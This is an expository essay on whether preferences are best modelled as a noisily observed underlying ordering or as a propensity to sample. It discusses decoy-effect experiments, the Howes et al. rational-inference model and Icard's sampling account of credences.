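# Structural and dispositional models of preference, and whether data can decide between them

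## What is approximate rationality, and why must it say what a preference is?

A preference is a comparative attitude. Someone who prefers tea to coffee considers tea more desirable. Theories of rational choice usually assume that a person's preferences stay the same across occasions and menus, but people's choices are less stable. Someone who chooses twice between the same two options may well choose differently the second time, and adding an option that nobody wants can switch her choice from one of the original options to the other. Structural and dispositional models describe such a person differently. A structural model identifies her preferences with an underlying ordering that she observes only with noise. A dispositional model identifies them with her propensity to sample, which means coming up with one ranking on some occasions and a different one on others, and it doesn't require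 a stored ordering behind that propensity.

Both models borrow their vocabulary from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices ought to fit together.

### Preferences, utilities and credences

Decision theory starts from a set of options and an agent who compares them in pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out two conditions under which these comparisons form a preference ordering. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options, even if she finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then she ranks C at least as high as A. When both conditions hold over a finite set of options, we can assign each option a number, called its utility, so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher number.

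Numbers of this sort record only the order of the options, which is too little for choices that involve risk. A coin toss between prizes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between prizes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But replacing 5 with 10 keeps the prizes in the same order and raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now looks better. Decision theorists therefore use lotteries to measure how far apart the options are. Suppose someone would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 0.75.

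Outside lotteries the probabilities do not come printed on the ticket, and the agent has to rely on her credences, which are degrees of belief in the form of probabilities. To find the expected utility of an act, she takes each way the world might turn out, multiplies the utility of the result by her credence that the world will turn out that way, and adds up the products. A walker who is deciding about an umbrella might have these (made-up) numbers:

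| | No rain (credence 0.7) | Rain (credence 0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Walk with umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |

By the standard of expected utility she should leave the umbrella at home.

Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition treat preferences as nothing more than choices, or dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgement that explains those dispositions. If preferences are choice dispositions, completeness is guaranteed, since a person in front of a menu has to choose something, but if they are judgements, completeness can fail, because she may have no view on how two very different options compare. So changing what counts as a preference can change which conditions of rationality a person meets, even if her behaviour stays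 the same.

### Ideal standards and actual people

Decision theory describes an ideal agent, and real people fall short of that ideal. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* (*Oxford Studies in Philosophy of Mind*, vol. 3, 2023), Sara Aronowitz uses the term "approximate rationality" for work that combines ideal theories of rationality with psychology to explain how real agents are rational, or fail to be.

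"Approximate rationality" is a deliberately broad label. It covers bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's 1950s proposal to replace the all-knowing chooser of economics with one whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. It also covers the psychologist John Anderson's rational analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this as explaining a behaviour by working out the best solution available to an organism with given goals, surroundings and limits.

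Some of this work concerns problems that an ideal agent never has. The psychologist Dedre Gentner has studied how people arrive at new theories by analogy, as Kepler did when he likened the power that moves the planets to light. An agent who could construct every possible hypothesis would not need analogies, but they may be the sensible way for a limited agent to proceed. On Aronowitz's reading of Gentner's approach, evidence that real discoverers think this way is also some evidence that it is a rational way to think.

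Aronowitz argues against leaving philosophers to set the standard of rationality while psychologists measure behaviour, because a standard of perfection need not imply a ranking of imperfect ways of deciding. Suppose one way of deciding succeeds in the environments people tend to meet, and another succeeds in an equally large range of remote, merely possible environments. Anyone who calls the first closer to rationality is relying on facts about the environment as well as on the ideal. And since nobody is ideally rational, we could never use a theory without a ranking of approximations to judge one piece of human behaviour more rational than another.

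The dependence may go deeper. Watching people succeed can alert theorists to forms of optimisation they had overlooked, and on some views, including Hilary Kornblith's, empirical facts help determine what an ideal thinker is. Psychology may also need norms. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson tied beliefs and intentions to the interpretation of behaviour as goal-directed, in which the interpreter favours, other things being equal, the reading on which the agent's actions make sense. Aronowitz suggests that if scientists studied people exactly as they study volcanoes, there might be no psychology at all. These arguments depend on disputed positions about minds and norms, but the argument about ranking assumes much less and is probably enough to motivate the project.

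Anyone who takes up the project must say how, exactly, people are rational. Many of the proposed standards are conditions on preferences, so to apply one to a real person, a theorist must first decide whether her preferences are her choices, some state behind them, or a tendency of some kind. The decision would hardly matter for someone whose choices were perfectly steady.

### A third dish on the menu

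Aronowitz's example of a less steady one is a diner who thinks a restaurant offers only two dishes, Xi'an noodles and eggplant. She is more or less indifferent, but on reflection the eggplant sounds a little tastier. Before she orders, she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles. She has always found these less tasty than Xi'an noodles, which have more interesting spices, so the discovery adds nothing she would want to eat. Still, she finds herself leaning towards the Xi'an noodles.

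The Lanzhou noodles are a decoy, an added option that is similar to one of the original options but worse. A decoy tends to draw choices towards the option it resembles. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) recounts experiments that found this effect in choices among cars, restaurants, beers and gambles.

The diner's change of mind seems irrational, and it seems to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In Aronowitz's version of IIA, someone who prefers A to B when these are the only options does not prefer B to A in any larger set that contains both. Kenneth Arrow's original condition of that name comes from voting theory, but elsewhere the name now usually refers to a pair of principles from Amartya Sen. Aronowitz deliberately uses a weaker condition than Sen's principles, so that anyone who violates it also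 violates them.

IIA follows if every option has a fixed value and the agent chooses the option with the highest value. Suppose the eggplant has a value of 6.1, the Xi'an noodles 6 and the Lanzhou noodles 4. Adding the Lanzhou noodles to the menu doesn't change the values of the other two dishes, so the diner chooses the eggplant from either menu. A true violation of IIA would therefore mean that no set of fixed values, combined with this rule, could describe what the diner wants.

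The waiter can't tell from her choices alone whether she has violated IIA, because IIA in this form is a condition on preferences. He knows that she would have taken the eggplant from the short menu and that she took the Xi'an noodles from the long one. To conclude that she violated IIA, he must also assume that each choice matched her preference at the time. Otherwise, she may have preferred the eggplant throughout and misjudged her own tastes when the third dish appeared, or preferred the Xi'an noodles throughout and misjudged her tastes earlier, with the short menu. In either case, her preference between the two dishes stayed the same, so she satisfies IIA.

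The usual name for the phenomenon, "preference reversal", obscures this possibility. It is safest to use the name for a change in which of two options a person chooses when a further option appears, leaving open whether any preference has changed. A reversal is then evidence that the person has violated IIA, but a good enough account of the choices could outweigh it.

Another way to defend the diner is to redescribe her options. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in a similar way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by arguing that an option's description should include the context if the context changes how the option strikes the agent. "Xi'an noodles, the better of two noodle dishes" would then be a different option from "Xi'an noodles, the only noodles", so the diner would never have compared the same pair twice. But the finer the descriptions, the less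 IIA rules out. The structural and dispositional models keep the options as they are and explain the choices by features of the agent instead.

### Sampling, noise and bias

If the diner did misjudge her own tastes, something must have kept her from judging them correctly. In both models the diner samples, which means she draws values at random, each with a certain probability, and uses the draws in place of a full calculation. The philosopher Thomas Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, gives a simple rule for deciding by sampling: the agent draws a number of possible states of the world, adds up each act's utility across them, and picks the act with the highest total.

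The walker with the umbrella can follow Icard's rule. She imagines the afternoon a few times instead of multiplying by 0.7 and 0.3. Each imagined afternoon is independently dry with probability 0.7 and wet with probability 0.3. If she imagines it once, she takes the umbrella if it is wet, which happens 30 per cent of the time. If she imagines it three times, she takes the umbrella only if at least two of the afternoons are wet, which happens about 22 per cent of the time. If she imagines it eleven times, she takes the umbrella about 8 per cent of the time. The more times she imagines it, the closer she comes to always leaving the umbrella behind, which was the answer in the table.

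The underlying distribution is the set of probabilities that the samples follow, here 0.7 and 0.3. Something in the walker might store those two numbers, or she might just be built so that dry afternoons come to mind more often than wet ones.

Her mistakes so far come from noise, which is random error that averages out over many samples. Bias is error that can remain however many samples she draws. Suppose she was recently caught in the rain, and wet afternoons now make up 60 per cent of those that come to mind, although the distribution she is supposed to be sampling still gives rain a probability of 0.3. She now takes the umbrella on 60 per cent of occasions with a single draw and on about 75 per cent with eleven, so more sampling makes her choices more consistent but more often wrong.

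Psychologists also use "noise" for something they can observe directly. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to variability within one person who repeatedly faces very similar choices, and proposes that much of it arises because the brain itself works by sampling. The paper cites a review of experiments in which people chose between two alternatives of similar expected value and later saw the same pair again. They reversed their choice on about 25 per cent of trials, even without a decoy. A diner who switches dishes once may therefore be showing only this ordinary variability, so detecting a decoy's effect requires looking for a change in how often people choose each dish.

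In both models the diner samples her own tastes, whereas the walker sampled the weather. Suppose that when she considers only eggplant and Xi'an noodles, she ranks the eggplant first on 60 occasions out of 100 and the noodles first on the other 40. According to the structural model, which Aronowitz adapts from the work of Howes and colleagues, she prefers the eggplant on all 100 occasions and misreads her preference on 40 of them. According to the dispositional model, which Aronowitz adapts from Icard's account of credences, her preference is the 60–40 propensity itself, and the 40 rankings express it as faithfully as the 60 do.

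The same formulas can predict her orders in either case. Aronowitz calls the choice between the two descriptions the individuation problem. It is not obvious whether more data on her choices, data on her brain, decision theory, or the greater simplicity of one account could settle it.

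## How does the structural model make a changed choice rational?

According to the structural model, the diner who switches to the Xi'an noodles has gained some evidence about her own preferences. She was unsure how the Xi'an noodles compared with the eggplant, and noticing that she clearly preferred them to a third dish gave her a reason to rate them more highly. Aronowitz adapts this explanation from Howes and colleagues, who developed it to account for several decades of experiments with decoys.

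### The decoy experiments

Huber, Payne and Puto reported the effect in 1982. As Howes and colleagues describe the study, 93 people chose between two options in each of several product categories. Neither option was better in every respect. One beer might be cheaper, for example, and the other of higher quality. Two weeks later the same people faced the same pairs again, but with a decoy that one of the options dominated, meaning that the option was better than the decoy on at least one feature and worse on none. The dominating option's share of choices rose by nine percentage points. Researchers call this option the target.

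Wedell repeated the test in 1991 with gambles, whose expected value anyone can work out. Two of the gambles, A and B, were worth about the same, and Wedell offered them once with a decoy that only A dominated and once with a decoy that only B dominated:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | $12 | $9.96 |
| B | 67% | $15 | $10.05 |
| Decoy near A | 78% | $10 | $7.80 |
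| Decoy near B | 62% | $13 | $8.06 |

Someone with a fixed ranking of A and B, and perfect access to it, would choose the same gamble whichever one the decoy was near. In about 20 per cent of cases, people chose A when the decoy was near A and B when the decoy was near B. Ordinary variability would produce some of these switches, but it should produce just as many in the opposite direction, and Wedell found fewer of those. A control decoy that was worse than both A and B produced no such imbalance, so adding a bad gamble isn't enough to cause it.

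Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, repeated Wedell's experiment with 150 students. The students mostly stuck to one gamble. When they switched between A and B, they followed the decoy in 66 per cent of cases if it was worse than the target on one feature, and in 57 per cent if it was worse on both. The 57 per cent result is too close to half to be convincing by itself. With the control decoys, the figure was 45 per cent. So a decoy seems to bias the variation already present in people's choices, and it leaves most of those choices unchanged.

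The effect also appears in tasks that don't involve preferences. Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found it when people picked the largest of three rectangles. Other researchers failed to find it with rectangles, and some have suspected that it depends on presenting options as numbers. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, ran four further experiments, reanalysed earlier data, and attributed the conflicting results to whether the displays contained genuine dominance.

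Howes and colleagues argue that the decoy matters to anyone who is unsure what the other options are worth. Many psychologists instead took the decoy effect as proof that people don't maximise value. In 1993 Tversky and Simonson argued that people go wrong by overcomplicating the task and attending to things that don't matter.

### A chooser who multiplies badly

The model, which has four parts, describes someone who wants the gamble with the highest expected value but cannot calculate or compare perfectly.

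She starts with expectations about gambles in general, based on rough knowledge of how common different probabilities and prizes are in her environment. To model Wedell's experiment, Howes and colleagues treated all probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely and fitted a bell-shaped curve, centred on about $20, to the prizes that Wedell used.

She then estimates what each gamble is worth to her. For a gamble with probability *p* and prize *v*, her estimate is

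*M* = *p*^α × *U*(*v*) + ε

Here *U*(*v*) is the utility of the prize, and ε is random noise that averages zero. The exponent α can bias her estimates by giving probabilities too much or too little weight. If α is 1 and the utility of a prize is just its dollar value, her estimates are correct on average. If α is greater than 1, she underweights all probabilities, and small ones proportionally more, so she leans towards safer gambles.

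She also compares the probabilities and the prizes of each pair of gambles, noting which is higher or that the two are about equal. Three gambles make three pairs, so she makes six comparisons. Each has a small chance of failing, in which case she records "higher", "lower" or "equal" at random. In the model, the errors in the comparisons must be at least partly independent of the errors in her estimates. Otherwise, she would learn nothing from the comparisons that she had not already learned from calculating.

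Finally, she works out the average *p* × *v* among gambles from her environment that would have given her exactly these estimates and comparisons, and she chooses the gamble with the highest average. Howes and colleagues computed these averages with a program that generated at least a billion sets of three gambles, simulated the noisy observations of each set, and averaged the true expected values of the sets that produced the same observations. The calculation establishes the best choice for someone with these limitations, but nobody supposes that people do it in their heads.

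It is easier to see why the decoy matters if she has only comparisons, not estimates. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and so are all prizes from $0 to $30. She knows only that A has the better chance of winning and B the larger prize. The higher of two random probabilities averages two-thirds and the lower averages one-third, while the larger prize averages $20 and the smaller $10. So A is worth two-thirds of $10 on average, and B is worth the same amount, one-third of $20.

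Now add the decoy near A. It falls between A and B in its chance of winning, and its prize is the smallest. A therefore has the highest of three probabilities, which averages three-quarters, and the middle prize, which averages $15. B has the lowest probability, averaging one-quarter, and the largest prize, averaging $22.50. A is now worth twice as much as B:

| | A | B | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
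| No decoy | $6.67 | $6.67 | |
| Decoy near A | $11.25 | $5.63 | $3.75 |
| Decoy near B | $5.63 | $11.25 | $3.75 |

She has learned from the decoy that B's chance of winning is low even compared with a third gamble, and that A's prize is not the worst on offer. Howes and colleagues ran a similar analysis with other distributions, in which B was slightly better on average without the decoy and A was better with it. In that environment, a chooser who saw only the rankings and never changed her mind would be making a mistake. In the full model she also has her estimates, and the comparisons matter most when the estimates for A and B are close.

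### The proof with three utilities

Howes and colleagues also give a short proof that doesn't describe the options by probabilities and prizes. Suppose that A, B and D have utilities drawn at random from the same distribution, with no ties, and that the chooser knows nothing else about them. The six possible orders, from best to worst, are ABD, ADB, BAD, BDA, DAB and DBA. All six are equally likely, so the chance that B is better than A is 1/2.

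Now she learns that B is better than D. This rules out three of the orders and leaves ABD, BAD and BDA. B is better than A in two of them, so the chance that B is better than A has risen to 2/3. By Bayes' rule,

P(B > A given B > D) = P(B > A and B > D) / P(B > D) = (2/6) / (3/6) = 2/3

She has learned nothing about A, but B has beaten a randomly chosen rival, so B is likely to be better than average.

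The proof depends on her not learning how A compares with D. If she also learns that A is better than D, only ABD and BAD remain, and the chance that B is better than A goes back to 1/2. This fits the failure of Wedell's control decoy, which was worse than both of the other gambles. The diner must therefore find it harder to compare the Lanzhou noodles with the eggplant than with the Xi'an noodles, which seems plausible because two noodle dishes differ in fewer ways. *Random Choice and Learning* (Natenzon, 2019) builds another model around this idea, in which context affects choices because an imperfectly informed agent responds optimally to how easy the options are to compare. An analyst can use the model to recover stable preferences from choices that shift with context.

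The assumption that D comes from the same distribution as A and B is more troublesome, because in the experiments it doesn't. Wedell designed each decoy to be worse than a particular target, and each gamble was the target in turn, so the position of the decoy carried no information about which gamble was better. A participant who understood the design would have ignored the decoy. Likewise, a customer would ignore an overpriced television if they suspected that the shop had displayed it to make the one beside it look good.

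Howes and colleagues can reply that people bring to the laboratory a habit that serves them well elsewhere. This is reasonable, but it depends on what choices are like elsewhere, and the model's environment was fitted to Wedell's own gambles. Howes and colleagues did test one possible difference, that large prizes in everyday gambles tend to come with small chances of winning. The model still produced reversals unless the negative correlation between prize and probability was stronger than about −0.9.

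### How well does the model fit what people do?

Without noise in the calculation, the model produces no reversals, because someone who knows exactly what A and B are worth has nothing to learn from D. Reversals increase as the calculation becomes noisier and decrease as the comparisons become less reliable. In simulations with noisy calculation, a chooser who used both calculation and comparisons earned more than one who only calculated. Howes and colleagues argue from this result that reversals are rational, because the policy that produces them also earns more.

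Three numbers were adjusted to fit the model to Wedell's data: the calculation noise (0.35 in the best fit), the probability of error in each comparison (0.1) and the weighting exponent α (1.5). The model's average error was then 1.2 percentage points. With that exponent and no noise, the chooser would value A at about 9.1 and B at about 8.2, which is consistent with a general leaning towards the safer gamble in Wedell's data.

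The model has three adjustable numbers and only a handful of rates to match, so a close fit is not very surprising. In a more informative analysis, they fitted the model only to how often people switched against the decoys, then used it to predict how often people would switch with the decoys. It correctly predicted an effect for each of Wedell's three kinds of asymmetric decoy and none for the control, but the predicted effects were larger than the real ones. So people seem to make less use of the comparisons than the ideal chooser would.

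The same assumptions account for two related effects. In the compromise effect, people favour an option that lies between two more extreme ones. In the similarity effect, people choose an option less often when a very similar and equally good one is added. A theory designed only to explain dominated decoys would not necessarily predict either effect.

The evidence on time pressure is more ambiguous. Pettibone gave people 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to look at three options, and the decoy effect was weaker when they had less time. This counts against the idea that reversals are hasty mistakes that people would correct on reflection. The model fits the results well if we assume that hurrying makes people's comparisons less reliable but doesn't make their calculations noisier. If it made the calculations noisier instead, the model would predict more reversals. The first assumption isn't obviously right,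 because it implies that hurrying makes it harder to see that 83 is more than 78 but no harder to multiply 0.83 by 12.

A later version of the model, in *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Chang and Howes, 2021), drops the assumption that people make every observation before they choose. At each step, an artificial agent decides whether to calculate a value, compare two features or choose a gamble. Each calculation or comparison carries a small penalty, and the agent gains a point for choosing the best gamble and loses one for choosing any other. After training by trial and error, the agent showed the decoy effect in Wedell's three asymmetric conditions and not in the control, so the effect doesn't depend on gathering information without penalty.

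Most decoy experiments use targets and competitors of equal value, so participants lose nothing by reversing their preference. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017) varied the difference in value. With gambles described in words and numbers, people still showed the effect when one gamble was worth 20 per cent more than the other, and to some extent when it was worth twice as much, but not when it was worth four times as much. The model predicts a decline of this kind because people can detect a large difference despite the noise.

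But people sometimes chose the worse gamble because of a decoy. A good policy can lose on some occasions and still gain overall. In this experiment, though, each gamble was the target equally often, so a habit of following the decoy had no gains to offset the losses. Whether the habit is rational again depends on whether it produces gains outside the laboratory.

Hao and Lewis looked for the gains directly. When they repeated Wedell's experiment, students who reversed more often also chose gambles with a higher average expected value. Hao and Lewis take this to be consistent with the theory of Howes and colleagues. The analysis was exploratory, however, and carelessness may explain the result. A and B were always worth about $10, so students lowered their averages mainly by choosing a decoy, which also ruled out a reversal in that pair. Careless students would therefore have had both lower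 averages and fewer reversals, even if following the decoys had no benefit.

### Phantom decoys

The model also makes a prediction about options that people see but can't have. A phantom decoy, as Trueblood and Pettibone (2015) define it in *The Phantom Decoy Effect in Perceptual Decision Making*, is an option that is superior to the target but unavailable when the time comes to choose. (Aronowitz uses "phantom" more loosely, as another word for a decoy. In the standard sense the Lanzhou noodles are not a phantom, because they are worse than the Xi'an noodles and the diner could order them.)

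A phantom should make the target less attractive. In the proof with three utilities, suppose the chooser learns that the phantom, D, is better than the target, B. The remaining orders, from best to worst, are ADB, DAB and DBA. B is better than A in only one of them, so the chance that B is better than A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The full model also predicts fewer choices of the target.

Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, showed people three gambles for eight seconds, removed one (the decoy), and gave them two seconds to choose between the other two. When the decoy had dominated one of the remaining gambles, people chose that gamble less often. Spitmaan, Horno and colleagues (2019), in *Combinations of low-level and high-level neural processes*, used a similar design with 108 people and got the same result on average, but only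 some people showed strong, consistent decoy effects.

With consumer goods, the effect is often the opposite. Pettibone and Wedell (2007), in *Testing alternative explanations of phantom decoy effects*, found that a phantom tends to increase choices of the target. For example, if the best computer is out of stock, people tend to choose the one most like it. The increase was significant for four of the five phantom positions in their first experiment and two of the five in their second.

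In the second experiment, Pettibone and Wedell also divided 262 participants by the size and direction of the effect. The phantom reliably increased choices of the target for 79 people, had a mixed effect or none for 156, and reduced such choices for 27. Howes and colleagues suggest that the 27 were choosing rationally. This is weak support because sorting people by how they responded is likely to produce some group that responded in the predicted direction, even though this group did so for all five positions.

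Part of the conflict may come from when people learn that an option is unavailable. Scarpi and Pizzi (2013), in *The Impact of Phantom Decoys on Choices and Perceptions*, told some participants in advance that the best option was unavailable and let others find out only after they had tried to choose it. This phantom option increased choices of the target in the first group and reduced them in the second. The participants in the two gambling studies could not know which gamble would disappear, so they were more like the second group.

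This makes the results more orderly, but it doesn't solve the model's problem. If D is better than B, that counts equally against B whether or not D is in stock. Howes and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't straightforwardly make different predictions for the two groups. When people know that an option is unavailable, something besides inference from comparisons must affect their choices, and it may also have some effect when the decoy is an ordinary one.

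### Is she unsure of the options or of her own preferences?

Howes and colleagues call their chooser's estimate a noisy calculation of her own subjective expected utility. Aronowitz takes this to mean that she has imperfect access to her own mind. On this reading, she has a stable set of utilities that satisfies IIA, but the part of her that makes decisions has no direct access to them. It receives noisy samples of them and makes the best choice it can from those. When the Lanzhou noodles appear, it gets further evidence of what she has valued all along.

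The equations fit this reading less well than the phrase does. In the gambling experiments, the comparisons rank the probabilities and prizes printed in front of the participant. She is ultimately trying to estimate *p* × *v*, the gamble's average payout, which does not depend on her tastes, so without any noise she would learn what each gamble pays on average but nothing about herself.

Someone looking at an 83 per cent chance of $12 might misread the figures, multiply them wrongly, or be unsure how much she minds the risk of getting nothing. She is unsure of her own preferences only in the last case. A multiplication error is internal noise in the sense that it happens in her head, but it is an error about the gamble. Howes and colleagues don't say which mechanisms produce the noise.

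The model represents personal attitudes with the utility function *U* and the exponent α. But these are fixed features of how the chooser calculates, and she isn't trying to find out what they are. Since the quantity she estimates leaves out α, a weighting of 1.5 works more like a distortion of the gamble's value than a taste for safety that she ought to respect.

The experiments with rectangles support the same conclusion. The area of a rectangle is its height times its width, just as the expected value of a gamble is its probability times its prize, so the same reasoning applies to both. Misjudging which rectangle is largest reflects a mistake about area rather than a preference. If noisy calculation and comparison explain the decoy effect in both cases, finding the effect among gambles gives no special reason to believe in hidden preferences.

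The proof with three utilities is closer to what Aronowitz needs, because the chooser is uncertain about the utilities themselves and changes her mind when she ranks two options by how good they are for her. But a diner could be unsure of a dish's utility for two different reasons. She may not know how this kitchen prepares its noodles, or she may know exactly what will arrive and be unsure how much she would enjoy it. The proof is the same in both cases, although only the second involves a barrier inside her.

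In some of Hao and Lewis's experiments, which option is the decoy depends on the participant's values. In one scenario, an overcrowded jail has to release a robber, and the candidates differ in their motives and in the age of their victims. Most people in a pilot study thought it more excusable to rob someone to help a sick child than to help a sick parent. For anyone who thinks the opposite, the intended target and decoy swap roles.

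Hao and Lewis used the rankings of 57 people to simulate how people with those rankings would choose, then compared the results with the choices of 456 other participants. The simulation predicted fairly well which scenarios would produce many reversals. So the comparisons behind a decoy effect can be comparisons of a person's own values. The simulation gives each person a ranking and adds occasional errors in choice. It doesn't include the further claim that behind this ranking is a more complete ordering, which the person sees only through noise.

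We should therefore treat Aronowitz's structural model as an adaptation of the theory of Howes and colleagues in which the hidden quantity is a fact about the person rather than the option. This adaptation suits food, because a dish has no payout to calculate and its value depends largely on who is eating it. Economists make similar assumptions elsewhere. People often choose one lottery over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected, and *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) explains such inconsistencies as noisy expressions of a single underlying preference. But evidence that people calculate badly with printed numbers doesn't show that they have poor access to their own tastes, so that part of the structural model requires separate evidence.

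Treating the diner as uncertain about her own tastes also creates a puzzle that doesn't arise for gambles. A participant in Wedell's experiment had never seen the decoy before, so she learned something new by comparing it with the target. The diner has always found Lanzhou noodles less tasty than Xi'an noodles. If this is evidence about how much she likes Xi'an noodles, she had it before she opened the menu, and an ideal reasoner would already have taken it into account. She could then learn nothing about her tastes from seeing Lanzhou noodles on the menu, only that the kitchen serves them.

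The best reply is probably that she doesn't have all her evidence in view at once. She knows how the two noodle dishes compare, but she doesn't use that knowledge until the menu brings it to mind, and then it affects her choice as a new observation would. This is psychologically plausible and fits the idea that she decides by drawing samples. But it means her choice depends on which comparisons happen to come to mind, as well as on the underlying ordering that the structural model assumes.

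## How can a preference be a propensity to sample?

The dispositional model does not assume the underlying ordering. It extends Icard's view of credences to preferences, and the view is easier to understand in the case of credences.

According to Icard, a person's credence in an event is roughly the proportion of times that her intuitive model of the world would produce that event. An intuitive model, also called a generative model, is whatever in her mind lets her come up with instances of a thing, such as a typical kitchen or tomorrow's weather. Icard counts her propensities to produce these instances as credences only if they capture how plausible things look to her, respond in some way to evidence, and combine with her desires to guide her actions.

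### Why doubt that minds contain probabilities?

Icard discusses three common doubts, using the example of guessing what a room in someone's home contains. Before hearing anything about the room, most people would think it more likely to contain a chair than a stove. If they learn that it has a sink, they may well change their minds.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman raised the doubt about complexity. To be ready for any piece of news, a person would need probabilities for a huge number of combinations. Even five objects (a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink) allow 32 possible rooms. There are also 80 conditional probabilities, because for each object she could hear about any of 16 selections from the other four. With 40 objects there are over a trillion possible rooms.

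Credences may not be precise numbers. Nobody seems to have a credence of exactly 0.81, rather than 0.81001, that a room contains a chair, and it's hard to imagine a measurement that could tell these apart.

The doubt about coherence comes from experiments in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a combination of two things more probable than one of them. Someone who makes this mistake about a room thinks it is more likely to have both a stove and a sink than to have a stove. No set of probabilities allows this, since every room with both has a stove.

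### Pegs and furniture

Icard's simplest example of a sampling propensity is the Galton box, a board of evenly spaced pegs with a row of slots underneath. A ball dropped from the top bounces off the pegs at random and lands in a slot. After many drops, the balls form an approximate bell curve. Each ball is a sample from that distribution, but the box contains no record of the curve, its average or its spread. Aronowitz describes the sample here as the "real" thing and the distribution as the abstraction.

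The room needs something more elaborate, because the objects depend on one another. Icard uses a Boltzmann machine, a small neural network with one node for each object. A node is either on or off, and each of the ten pairs of nodes has a weight. The weight is 1.1 between the stove and the sink, which tend to occur together, and −1.1 between the stove and the chair, which don't. The network repeatedly picks a node at random and adds up the node's weights to all the nodes that are currently on. If the total is *t*, the node comes on (or stays on) with probability

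1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

After enough steps, the nodes that are on make up one sampled room. To sample only rooms with a window and a lamp, we hold those two nodes on and let the other three vary. Here are some of the probabilities that result:

| What she knows about the room | Chair | Stove |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| It has a window and a lamp | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| It has a sink | 0.38 | 0.56 |

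Icard reports 0.81, 0.30 and 0.56, and the other figures follow from the same weights. Learning that there is a sink makes a stove more likely than a chair, as it does for most people.

The 0.81 is a weighted average over three situations, all with the window and lamp on. If the stove and sink are both off, the chair's total is 2.0, so it comes on with probability 0.88. If only one of them is on, the total falls to 0.9 and the probability to 0.71. If both are on, the total is −0.2 and the probability is 0.45. These situations arise about 69, 23 and 7.5 per cent of the time.

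So the ten weights determine all 80 conditional probabilities, but nothing stores any of them. Extracting a figure such as 0.81 from the weights takes a calculation that the network never performs, even if the weights count as a compressed record of the distribution. Any other part of the mind that used the network could only run it and register which rooms came out.

### From samples to answers

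An agent with a propensity to imagine rooms still needs a way to turn what it imagines into an answer. Under Icard's Decision Rule A, the agent draws some number of samples, gives the answer that comes up most often, and breaks any tie at random.

Suppose someone hears that a room has a window and a lamp and has to say whether it has a chair. With one sample she says "chair" with probability 0.81. A second sample makes no difference, because whenever the two disagree she has to choose at random. With three samples she says "chair" if at least two of the rooms have one, which has probability

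0.81³ + 3 × 0.81² × 0.19 ≈ 0.905

With five samples the figure is about 0.95. Her credence is 0.81 throughout, and only the reliability of her answer changes.

Rule A suits questions where every right answer is worth the same and every wrong answer is worth nothing. Rule B covers the other cases. The walker with the umbrella followed Rule B when she imagined a few afternoons and added up the utility of each act.

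When a person draws few samples, their answers can vary a lot. Icard considers someone asked whether a room with a stove also has a sink, and says that three samples would very probably lead to a yes. But his weights give a yes a probability of about 0.56 per sample and 0.6 for the majority of three, so the person would say no about two times in five.

This unsteadiness is part of Icard's answer to the doubt about coherence. The propensities always obey the laws of probability because they are the probabilities of a random process, but her answers can break them. Suppose she judges "a stove" and "a stove and a sink" by imagining one room for each. In the network these have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.17, so on about 12 per cent of occasions the room she imagined for "a stove and a sink" has both, while the room she imagined for "a stove" has no stove.

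More samples would correct that error, so it can't fully explain a mistake that many people make systematically. Icard suggests that they may also use different processes for the two questions. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people judged that English words are more likely to end in "-ing" than to have "n" as the second-last letter, although every word of the first kind is also of the second. Words ending in "-ing" are easier to recall, so separate searches of memory would give this result. If this explanation is right, people who make the mistake don't have incoherent credences, but they have used their sampling abilities badly.

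A propensity can have an exact value that nobody knows. We don't expect to learn a coin's exact bias by looking at it, and Icard sees no reason to expect introspection to reveal the exact probabilities with which we imagine things.

### Overweighted relative to what?

The network takes time to settle. Suppose the window and lamp are held on, the other three nodes start switched off, and the process stops after one step. The chair has a one-in-three chance of being picked and, if picked, a 0.88 chance of coming on, so the room has a chair with probability 0.29 instead of 0.81. Icard mentions evidence that people's estimates may be drawn towards an arbitrary starting number because their sampling stops too early. But if a person always stops early, it is unclear whether her credence is 0.29, the probability that she imagines a chair, or 0.81, the probability she would approach with more time.

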